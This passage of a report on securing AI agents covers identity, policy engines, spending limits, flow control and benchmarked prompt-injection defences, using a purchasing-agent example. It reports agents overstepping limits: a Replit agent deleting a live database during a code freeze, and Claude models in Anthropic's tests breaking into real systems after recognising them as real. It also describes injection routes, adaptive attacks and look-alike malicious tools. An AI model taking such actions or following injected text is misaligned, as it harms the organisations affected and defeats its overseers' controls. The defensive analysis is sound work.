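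The agent gets access to other systems through an access package, a bundle of permissions that someone requests and that expires on a set date. Microsoft says the packages keep access intentional, auditable and time-bound. The purchasing agent's package might give it access to the contract store and the ordering system for six months. In access reviews, people check whether the agent still needs the access it has.

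Conditional access adds another check before an agent reaches a resource. Microsoft's software watches for unusual or unauthorised activity and assigns each agent identity a risk level, which also takes account of risk to the user. A policy can then block high-risk agents, and Microsoft supplies a basic policy that does this. If the purchasing agent tried to open personnel files at 3 a.m., the software might raise its risk level and block it.

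Risk detection depends on misuse looking unusual. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the attacker used an agent to change contracts and approve payments, which the agent had permission to do. Risk detection might miss such an attack, although a sudden change in the number or size of payments could reveal it.

Access reviews may also struggle to keep up with the number of identities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, writes that non-human identities, which include ordinary programs as well as agents, outnumber human ones by more than 50 to 1 in many enterprises. It adds that quarterly reviews cannot cope with a population that grows daily. At a ratio of 50 to 1, a company with 200 employees would have 10,000 non-human identities to review every three months. Expiry dates are more dependable than reviews at this scale because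 access ends without anyone having to act.

Google Cloud introduced a comparable feature in late 2025 for agents on its hosting service, Vertex AI Agent Engine. Each agent receives its own identity based on SPIFFE, and administrators grant permissions directly to that identity. Google also ties the agent's access tokens to a certificate held where the agent runs, so a thief can't use a copied token elsewhere. Microsoft's description of its product concentrates on administration, such as who sponsors an agent and when its access ends, while Google's feature deals more directly with the kind of theft that affected Drift's customers. A company using either product still has to make sure its contract system applies the overlap rule, because neither vendor knows which contracts a junior buyer may read.

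### What NIST has decided since February 2026

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for help with basic questions, including what should count as strong authentication for an agent and how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a user. Co-author Ryan Galluzzo said in a conference talk, reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, that NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than replace them. The concept paper had focused on agents inside companies, but NIST decided to cover consumers' agents as well.

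NIST gave its first answers on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets. Every agent should have an accountable identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved in higher-stakes actions. Organisations should set an agent's permissions independently of its reasoning and keep a tamper-evident log of its activity that the agent can't change.

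These tenets rule out borrowed logins and shared keys. They also support the overlap rule, since NIST says that preventing a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions, in which the same request always gets the same answer. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples.

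Others have also said that identity systems fall short of what people expect. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for signing in, told NIST that agents and their users expect fine-grained results from access systems that are still maturing. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa says that the US government does not yet have a unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity.

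#### Fixed or task-specific identities

Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. A fixed identity gives the company a history to examine and a stable place to record the sponsor. A task-specific identity disappears when the work is done, so nobody can misuse it later, but the company will find it harder to notice when the same agent causes repeated problems.

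An agent with a fixed identity can still meet the requirement for temporary access by using temporary credentials. This would suit the purchasing agent, which does the same job every day and could receive new tokens for each request. For an agent that a program creates for 30 seconds to compare two spreadsheets, a temporary identity and a record of which agent or person started it may be enough.

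#### Least privilege for unpredictable actions

Booth and colleagues ask how to set minimum permissions for an agent with unpredictable needs. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, offers a partial technical solution. It lets a program request something more precise than a general scope, such as permission to read one named contract. The purchasing agent could start with almost no access and request access to each contract as it needed it.

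The extension makes narrow permissions possible, but a person or software still has to decide whether to grant each request. If the buyer decides, frequent requests may again lead them to approve without thinking. If software decides, the company has to write rules that separate reasonable requests from unreasonable ones for tasks it hasn't seen yet.

A valid permission also doesn't prove that the user wanted the action. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, told the same conference as Galluzzo that an agent may present a valid credential when nobody has verified the specific intent behind the action. His company proposes having a person confirm an action with a live face scan, which an agent can't supply. A scan would prove that a buyer was present when an order went through, but not that the buyer had read the order, since people approve many harmful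 actions when asked. iProov sells face verification, so it has an interest in recommending it.

#### Authority along a chain of agents

Delegation gets harder when one agent passes work to another. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, drawing on a post by the software company WorkOS, calls this the unresolved hard problem. When the purchasing agent starts a freight agent to collect quotes for a buyer, the overlap rule extends naturally to the longer chain:

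**permissions for the quote = buyer's ∩ purchasing agent's ∩ freight agent's**

Each new agent can only keep or reduce the permissions it receives, but it is difficult to prove to the last service in the chain that everyone before it followed this rule. Under the token exchange standard, a token can list the earlier agents, but services must base their decisions only on the user and the agent now acting. A service that follows the standard would see that the purchasing agent had been involved but would not apply that agent's limits. The authorisation server therefore has to apply the limits each time it issues a token.

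Transaction Tokens, a proposed specification, would carry the details of the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents, and help ensure that permissions shrink at each handover. Until such a standard is widely used, the manufacturer could have its authorisation server issue the freight agent a token that only allows it to request quotes, and could prevent the purchasing agent from sharing its own tokens.

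This arrangement works because one company runs every system in the chain. If the freight carrier replies through its own agent, the manufacturer can't look up that agent in its directory or limit what it does with the information it receives. Booth and colleagues did not include outside agents from untrusted sources in their initial project. For now, the purchasing agent should treat a message from the carrier's agent like an email from any other supplier.

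## Limits on tools and actions

Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing agent when the next delivery of bearings is due. The agent only needs to search the mailbox to answer, but both it and the buyer have permission to place orders, so hidden instructions in a supplier's email could still get the agent to spend money. To prevent this, the company has to limit the actions the agent can take.

### Permissions that narrow with the task

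Díaz and colleagues argue that ordinary least privilege is not enough for agents, whose permissions should also change with the task, because an agent may face an almost unlimited range of situations and its model can reason badly in any of them. For the question about the delivery, the agent would have only the mailbox search. It would get the ordering tool when a buyer asked for an order.

NIST's definition of least privilege already refers to assigned tasks, so Google's version is arguably the old rule applied more often. The practical difference is still large, because no administrator can set permissions by hand for every request, so software has to work out what each task needs. It should do this before the agent reads anything from outside. If permissions are set after the agent has opened a supplier's email, an attacker's text can influence them as well.

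*ActGov* (2026) describes a research system that takes this approach. It restricts the agent to the minimum set of tools for the task, then allows a proposed call only if it also complies with further security rules.

Using the request to decide which tools to enable works best when the request is specific. The software can identify which tools it needs to "reorder the bearings at the contract price", but "deal with the supplier's email" could require an order, a reply or no action, and nobody can tell which without reading the email.

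### Four kinds of limit

A deployer can limit which tools an agent has, which arguments they accept, how much the agent may use them, and what its code can do on the computer that runs it. An argument is a value that the agent supplies with a tool call, such as a supplier or a quantity.

| Limit | Example for the purchasing agent | Harm it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Available tools | It can search email and contracts and place orders, but has no tool for changing bank details | A bad order placed with the ordering tool |
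| Accepted arguments | It can order only from approved suppliers, at the contract price | An unnecessary order from an approved supplier |
| Amount and frequency | It can place 20 orders a day, up to a fixed total | A harmful order within the allowance |
| Sandbox | Code it writes can calculate prices but cannot use the internet or open other files | Harm done through a tool outside the sandbox |

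Removing a tool is simple and dependable but often too crude. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared its own system for limiting tool calls with a defence that only switched whole tools on or off. The on-off defence stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work. If a task requires email, for example, that defence must allow email to everyone or to no one, but a limit on the tool's arguments can allow email to one address.

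### One purchase through a policy engine

Google's example rule for a policy engine blocks purchases over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. Díaz and colleagues do not mention smaller purchases, but presumably the engine allows them. Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing agent for replacement seals that cost $340:

1. The agent looks up the seals and proposes a call to the ordering tool, with the supplier, part number, quantity and total as arguments.
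2. The harness sends the proposed call to the policy engine. Nothing has reached the ordering system yet.
3. The engine checks that the tool is on its list and that the arguments are complete. In *Agentao* (2026), a research design with the same three outcomes of allow, ask and deny, unknown tools and malformed calls fail automatically.
4. The engine calculates the total from the quantity and the contract price, since the model may have supplied the wrong figure.
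5. The total is between $100 and $500, so the engine holds the call and shows the buyer the supplier, quantity and price.
6. The buyer approves, and the engine releases the call to the ordering system and records which rule it applied.

A $60 order would skip the fifth step, and the engine would block a $600 order outright. When Progent blocks a call, by default it sends the agent an error message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This lets the agent finish the legitimate parts of its task, but it may also prompt the agent to look for another way to carry out the blocked action.

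The engine can check more than the price. Díaz and colleagues suggest checking whether the action is reversible and whether the agent has recently processed untrusted data. For example, the manufacturer could require approval even for a $60 order if the agent had just read an email from outside the company. Engineers can test the rules in advance because the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same result.

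### Six purchases of $90

A limit on each purchase does not limit total spending. If the buyer needs parts costing $540, the engine blocks a single order for that amount but allows six orders of $90 without anyone's approval. This can happen even without an attacker, because an agent that receives an error about a $500 limit may try smaller orders.

The engine can prevent this by keeping a running total. Let *S* be the spending it has already allowed in the current period, and *a* the cost of the proposed purchase. The rule becomes:

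- **Block** if *S* + *a* is more than $500.
- **Ask** if *S* + *a* is between $100 and $500.
- **Allow** if *S* + *a* is less than $100.

If the buyer approves every request, the six purchases now go as follows:

| Purchase | Total before | Total with this purchase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $90 | Allow |
| 2 | $90 | $180 | Ask |
| 3 | $180 | $270 | Ask |
| 4 | $270 | $360 | Ask |
| 5 | $360 | $450 | Ask |
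| 6 | $450 | $540 | Block |

After four requests about $90 orders, the buyer may stop reading them. The company could instead apply the $100 threshold to single purchases and use the running total only for the upper limit. The engine would then allow the first five purchases and block the sixth.

The company also has to decide whose spending counts towards the total. If each of the four buyers has a separate $500 limit, the agent can spend $2,000 altogether. If they share one limit, one buyer's orders in the morning can block another's in the afternoon. If the total resets at midnight, the agent could spend $500 at 11:55 p.m. and another $500 ten minutes later. A rolling 24-hour total would prevent this. If several copies of the agent run at once, the engine has to reserve the money as soon as it allows a purchase. Otherwise, two copies could spend the same remaining $90.

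Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows mathematically that a gate with fixed rules can enforce only the policies its stored information can represent. A gate that keeps no record of earlier purchases therefore cannot enforce a spending limit, however carefully someone writes the rule. Ray also proves that if a policy uses two counters that can each rise and fall, no general method can answer certain basic questions about it. A spending total that falls after a refund is one such counter. It may be simpler to use a total that only rises during the spending period and have a person restore the allowance after a refund.

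### How limits perform in tests

Two research systems from 2025, Progent and CaMeL, enforce limits outside the model that runs the agent. Progent also writes the limits. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls and arguments, and ordinary software blocks everything else. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose a new list. A solver, which is software that checks logical statements, then compares the two. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if:

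***A(P′) ⊆ A(P)***

The new policy must not allow anything that the current one blocks without approval. An attacker's email might still trick the language model into proposing broader permissions, but the solver will detect the change and someone can refuse it.

CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, is stricter. It converts the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, and controls how data moves through that program. An email can supply a value, such as a delivery date, but cannot add a step to the program.

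Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI used for its hijacking tests. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to test *DRIFT*, a system that also plans in advance but lets the agent depart from the plan. DRIFT approves unplanned actions that only read data, and a model compares riskier ones with the user's request. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) then tested all three systems against attacks that adapt to the defence.

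| Tested by | Defence and agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, with defence | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Li and colleagues | DRIFT, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | 1.4% | Beat CaMeL's completion rate by 18.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | Progent, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | Up to 7 percentage points lost, depending on the model |
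| Ma and colleagues | DRIFT, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 6.4% | 18 percentage points lost |

Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. DRIFT caused large drops too, for example from 70.2% of tasks completed to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Defences that try to detect malicious text can reduce completion just as much, and two such filters cut the number of completed tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model.

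The results in the first two rows come from the developers of Progent and DRIFT testing their own systems. The less favourable results in the last two rows are probably closer to what a deployer should expect from a determined attacker. Two researchers worked on both AutoDojo and DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to make DRIFT look bad.

Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a lenient set-up in which the software accepted every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of updates needed approval. That is little work, but the result depends on the reviewer reading each change, and people who receive repeated approval requests often don't. Without any updates, the initial policy still reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from restricting the agent before it had read anything.

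#### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo makes planning in advance look easier than it often is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. To pay a bill, for example, the agent reads the file and sends the money, and software can predict both steps from the request. They built 60 harder tasks, averaging 7.1 steps and 33 tools, compared with about 3.5 and 20 in AgentDojo. Each task includes a legitimate instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

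CaMeL and DRIFT completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent because they relied on their initial plans. Progent's performance also dropped sharply, because choosing the right permissions is harder with a larger set of tools. Li and colleagues concluded that none of the nine defences in their main comparison was ready for real use, including DRIFT, which several of them had developed.

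The manufacturer could use a fixed plan for routine reorders, where the supplier, part and price are known in advance. A purchase that depends on the supplier's answer is more like the tasks in AgentDyn. For such a purchase, the agent could gather information and draft the order, and a buyer could place it.

Limits can increase the amount of work an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small programs that checked an agent's tool calls against the database before the calls ran. In the paper's benchmark, agents completed more tasks with these checks, which stopped mistakes that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. An ordering system that rejects an invalid part number can help in the same way, since the agent can correct the number and try again.

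Counting completed tasks can also mislead. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the attack text replaced the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could have completed the task. The number of tasks completed when there is no attack is therefore a better measure of how much a defence hinders the agent's work. A company that tests its own rules should also run the agent with the rules switched on, instead of only applying them to old logs. As Ray explains, blocking one action changes what the agent proposes next, and the logs don't include that change.

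### Instructions and limits

An instruction tells the model what it should do, while a limit determines what the systems around it will accept. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) illustrates the difference with an open-source customer support agent that calculates refunds and writes them to a database. Instructing the agent never to refund more than the order total makes an excessive refund less likely, but if an attacker persuades the agent to refund $10,000 on a $149 order, the instruction does not stop the database from accepting it.

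Saboo and Dong add three controls outside the model:

- **Signatures:** The agent signs every change to the database with its own cryptographic key, and the database rejects changes without a valid signature.
- **A sandbox:** Code written by the agent runs without network access, with 64 megabytes of memory, a tenth of a processor and five seconds to finish.
- **A gateway:** Separate software checks requests and proposed database changes against fixed rules, including a maximum refund.

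The signature proves which agent made a change, but a deceived agent can still sign an incorrect $10,000 refund. The sandbox does not stop it either, because the refund goes through the database rather than the agent's code. Only the gateway checks the amount. In the demonstration, its rule looks for the price of the example's only order, so a real shop would need a rule that looks up each order's total.

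The published example includes four automated tests, three for actions the gateway should block and one for a refund it should allow. Saboo and Dong do not report how many attacks get through or how many legitimate refunds the gateway blocks. Their agent is a useful template for developers, but its tests provide much weaker evidence than those of Progent and CaMeL.

#### The Replit database

In July 2025, an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a business's production (live) database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent evidently still had the power to delete the data, so the freeze was only an instruction to the agent.

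An administrator can enforce a freeze by removing the agent's permission to write to the live database until the freeze ends. If the agent still tried to delete the data, the database would reject the command. A company can also give a coding agent a separate copy of the database to work on, so that a mistake during ordinary development does not affect customers.

#### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

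A developer may also believe that a limit exists when it does not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

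In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and accessed several hundred rows of data from a company's live database. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's findings on 31 July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

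The models' own judgement did not reliably replace the missing limit. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in all four of its runs but continued. A newer, internal model stopped after identifying the target as real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to operational failures. It had turned off the safeguards that normally accompany its public models.

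The false statement about internet access may have made things worse, because the models took it as evidence that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a clear explanation of which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. Accurate instructions therefore help, but the network has to enforce the boundary. Anthropic also says it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand. A deployer can do this by trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox, and repeating the test whenever someone changes the configuration.

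### Writing rules for thousands of tools

The purchasing agent has only a few tools, and someone who knows the business could write its rules in an afternoon. A company with 1,000 tools that take five arguments each would have to consider 5,000 arguments. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive rules are hard to write at this scale.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on similar grounds. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes when they write them. The paper also warns that malicious text in a tool's output could cause Progent to relax its rules during an update. The solver can detect the relaxed rules, but this helps only if the approver refuses the change.

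Language models can help write the rules that limit agents. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that converts written instructions into enforceable rules and checks that the rules do not refer to things the model has made up. If the checking software fails, the system blocks the agent's actions. In field tests, however, rules that were too narrow made the agent so much less useful that developers switched off the protection altogether. A slightly looser rule may therefore protect a company better, because developers are more likely to leave it on.

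A company can reduce the work of writing rules by sorting its tools by what they do, as DRIFT does when it distinguishes reading data from changing it or contacting someone outside. It could write detailed rules for tools that spend money or alter records, use general rules for the rest, and block any tool it hasn't classified. Tools that only read data still need some limits, because they can expose confidential information.

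### Tools from other companies

An agent typically chooses a tool by reading a description written by the tool's developer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that poor or deliberately misleading descriptions make this choice unreliable, and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Someone can also publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. If the manufacturer adds a currency converter described as a required step for every order, the agent might send it the supplier's name and negotiated price, even though the converter needs only an amount and two currencies.

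The agencies recommend an approved list of tools, with regular security checks. The list should specify versions, since an update can change what a tool does after the company has approved it. The agencies also recommend describing every tool in the same format, without persuasive language. The manufacturer could write its own description of the currency converter and block any argument other than the amount and the currencies.

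*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes software that vets tools by applying explicit rules. The paper also reports encouraging results from tests of language models as judges, but the models were given organised facts about each tool and clear guidance. They were less convincing as the sole authority, and each decision costs money because the model has to process more text. The paper cautions that a set of rules that runs correctly may still be incomplete.

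Vetting is important because limits on tool calls can fail when a malicious tool looks legitimate. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a second benchmark, ASB, where it reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the remaining failures, the attacker's tool closely resembled a normal tool in name and description and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attacks succeeded.

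### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Each of the six small purchases was permitted, but together they added up to something the company wanted to prevent. Permissions for different tools can combine in the same way. Suppose the purchasing agent may add suppliers to the ordering system and may also place orders under $100 without approval. Each permission seems reasonable, but an attacker who controls the agent could add a fake supplier and then pay it through small orders.

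The manufacturer could prevent this by barring the agent from ordering from a supplier it added until a buyer has confirmed the supplier. It could also divide the work, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest, so that the agent that adds suppliers cannot place orders. Both solutions require someone to anticipate the combination. With 1,000 tools, there are almost a million ways to use one tool and then another, and longer sequences add more.

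Some harmful results do not break any rule that a policy engine could reasonably enforce. If a supplier's email persuades the agent to favour that supplier over an equally approved competitor, the tool, price and quantity may all be within limits. Shi and colleagues explicitly say that Progent cannot prevent this kind of manipulation. A buyer might notice the pattern by comparing the agent's choices over several months, but would not see it in any single order.

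### Checks by a second model

Google's second layer of defence is meant to cover these gaps. It uses AI models that may catch what the fixed rules miss, such as a strange sequence of orders. Díaz and colleagues suggest that a model examine the agent's plan, estimate the chance of a bad outcome, and send risky plans for review or trigger stricter rules.

Google now sells an agent platform that compares proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. The platform also has an Agent Gateway that enforces access policies, a sandbox for code, and a separate defence against prompt injection called Model Armor, according to Google Cloud Community. Plain-language rules could make it much easier to cover thousands of tools, since a purchasing manager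 can write "do not order from a supplier we have not used before" without learning a policy language.

A model still has to interpret that sentence, and can misinterpret it. Díaz and colleagues therefore consider model-based checks inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks were generally more effective against defences that relied on a model while the agent was running. On every model for which they reported figures, DRIFT, which uses a model to look for instructions that conflict with the user's request, let through more than twice as many adaptive attacks as standard ones.

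ActGov limits the model to labeling facts, such as whether a bank account number came from the buyer or from an email, and fixed rules decide what to do with each label. A wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision, but an attacker cannot change the rules through persuasion. A deployer can apply the same caution to any model-based check by letting it tighten the fixed limits but never loosen them. The model could then send a suspicious $60 order to a buyer for approval, but it could not release a $600 order that the policy engine had blocked.

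## Limits on the data an agent can read and send

Suppose a bearings supplier emails the purchasing agent to ask whether its latest quote is competitive, and a senior buyer tells the agent to reply. The agent is allowed to read the email, open contracts and send mail. If its reply includes a rival supplier's agreed price, the company has given away confidential information even though the agent had permission for every step.

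### Access control and flow control

Access control determines who may read a file, and flow control determines where the information in it may go afterwards. Companies have mostly left flow control to their employees' judgement, since a buyer who can open a contract usually knows not to forward it to a competitor. An agent may lack that judgement, or an attacker may trick it into forwarding the contract.

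Permission to read files does not determine how an agent may combine, share or retain their contents. Being allowed to read two contracts doesn't mean the agent may put both prices in one table for someone who is allowed to see only one of them. If it reads a contract for one buyer on Monday, it could still have the price in memory when another buyer asks a question on Friday.

The theory of flow control dates from the 1970s. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, describes several recent defences as extensions of that theory. It concludes that unsafe behaviour can arise "from influence, not content alone". For example, an order for 1,000 bearings looks the same whether a buyer asked for it or a supplier's hidden text led to it. Software has to track what the agent read to distinguish the two cases.

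### The lethal trifecta

A simpler approach is to avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of abilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that an attacker can use together to steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data

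His argument runs as follows:

1. A model follows instructions in the content it reads and cannot reliably tell who wrote them.
2. If the agent reads untrusted content, an attacker can put instructions in front of the model.
3. If the agent can also read private data, those instructions can make it fetch the data.
4. If it can communicate externally, they can make it send the data to the attacker.

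Removing any one of the three abilities stops the attack. Willison defines external communication broadly, to include requesting a web page, loading an image and showing the user a link to click.

Vendors are trying to weaken the first premise. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, none of the 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded, and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replies in his collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that he would love to believe it but wants more independent confirmation. By the usual rule of thumb, no breaches in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true breach rate of about 4%. Willison considers even 1% a failing grade because attackers will look for the attack that works.

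The record of earlier defences is a reason for caution. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

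Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. It does not cover an attack that gets the purchasing agent to order ten thousand unwanted bearings.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, the rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

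- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context window, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation. As in Willison's reasoning, an attack has to get from A through B to C, so removing any one of them stops it.

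Meta applies the rule to several hypothetical agents:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | Limit on the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent visits only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts, and the agent gets little private information |
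| Internal coding agent | B and C | Software filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it |

The purchasing agent seems to need all three: untrusted input (A), private data (B), and the ability to place orders and send email (C). The company can try to remove A by letting the agent read email only from approved suppliers, but a dishonest supplier or a hijacked account can still attack it. Without B, the agent cannot look up the agreed price. The company can restrict C by having a buyer approve each order and outgoing email, but its protection then depends on how carefully the buyer reads them. Meta gives the example of a user blindly confirming a warning to show how a design that follows its rule can still fail.

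Meta also admits that background work is hard to fit into the rule, because nobody is there to approve anything. The purchasing agent's overnight reorders are easier than most background work because they depend on stock levels and contract prices, so the agent can do them without reading email. The company could let the agent order from contracts at night (B and C), and during the day let it read email but only draft replies (A and B).

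An agent may also change which properties it has during a session, as long as it never completes the chain from A to C. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The purchasing agent would have to lose its ordering tool at the same point, because any hostile text it had read would still be in its context. A new session clears the context, but not the notes or memories the agent carries over.

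Willison at first praised the rule for covering changes of state, but then objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", although an agent with no private data can still do damage. One of the rule's creators accepted the criticism, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The creator described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection, and explained that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent with only A and C should not be able to reach anything important. This answers much of the objection, but a deployer still has to recognise which systems are sensitive. For example, the user who asked an assistant to book gym classes probably would not have considered the gym's waiting list sensitive.

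### Labels on a draft reply

The trifecta and the Rule of Two classify a whole agent or session. Flow control can be more precise because it follows each piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to everything an agent handles. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it.

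When an agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item was. Only people who may read both items may read the result:

**readers(draft) = readers(contract) ∩ readers(email)**

For the supplier's question about its quote, the labels would be:

| Item | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior buyer's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Rival's contract (confidential) | Trusted | Senior buyer, head of purchasing |
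| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Supplier, senior buyer |
| Draft reply based on both | Untrusted | Senior buyer |

FIDES then applies two rules before the agent can send the draft. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The second allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents:

**recipients ⊆ readers(draft)**

Sending the draft to the supplier fails both tests, because the model chose to send it after reading an untrusted email and the supplier is not one of the draft's permitted readers. The agent can still show the draft to the senior buyer.

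Deleting the rival's price from the draft would not change the draft's labels, because the model wrote the rest after reading the contract. A sentence such as "your quote is slightly too high" still reveals something about the rival's price, and software can't easily detect that. The agent can send a reply only if it writes one without opening the contract, or if the senior buyer checks the draft and releases it, which is called declassification.

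If the contract were with the supplier who sent the email, that supplier would already know the price. The company could list the supplier as a permitted reader of the contract, and the reply would then pass the second rule. A plain "confidential" stamp would not show which suppliers may read the contract.

#### Hiding the email from the planner

The reply would still fail the first rule, as would almost any answer to an outside email. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's work. The planning model receives a placeholder instead of the email and uses the buyer's request to determine that it should reply to this supplier. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the reply. A policy can then require the action and the recipient to come from trusted data while allowing untrusted data in the message. Instructions hidden in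 the email could still corrupt the wording of the reply, but they could not change the recipient or cause the agent to place an order.

When the next step depends on what the email contains, the planning model can send the second model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the supplier can deliver by 12 May. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among *n* options at most log₂ *n* bits, so there is very little room for a hidden command. The supplier can still lie about the date, as it could to a human buyer.

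### What flow control costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence. With the two rules enforced, no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or an ordinary agent. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
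|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

On these figures, a company that replaced an unprotected agent with FIDES would see the share of tasks completed fall from about five in six to half, a loss of usefulness that Costa and colleagues call modest. They also report a loss of only 6.3% with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, but they measured this with the rules switched off. With the rules on, FIDES running on o1 completed 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably handle the placeholders better.

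Better models will not recover every lost task, because the rules are meant to block some of them. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do. In about 44% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent has to read first.

In the test that produced the perfect security result, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew where the attacks would come from. The result is good evidence that the rules work when the labels are correct, but a real company has to label its data without knowing what an attacker will try.

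FIDES controls what the agent sends, but even when the labels are correct, an observer can learn protected information from the agent's actions. If the purchasing agent asks a supplier for a new quote only when a rival's price is lower, the request itself reveals something about that price. Costa and colleagues decided not to block such indirect flows because doing so would rule out too many ordinary actions.

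#### Label creep

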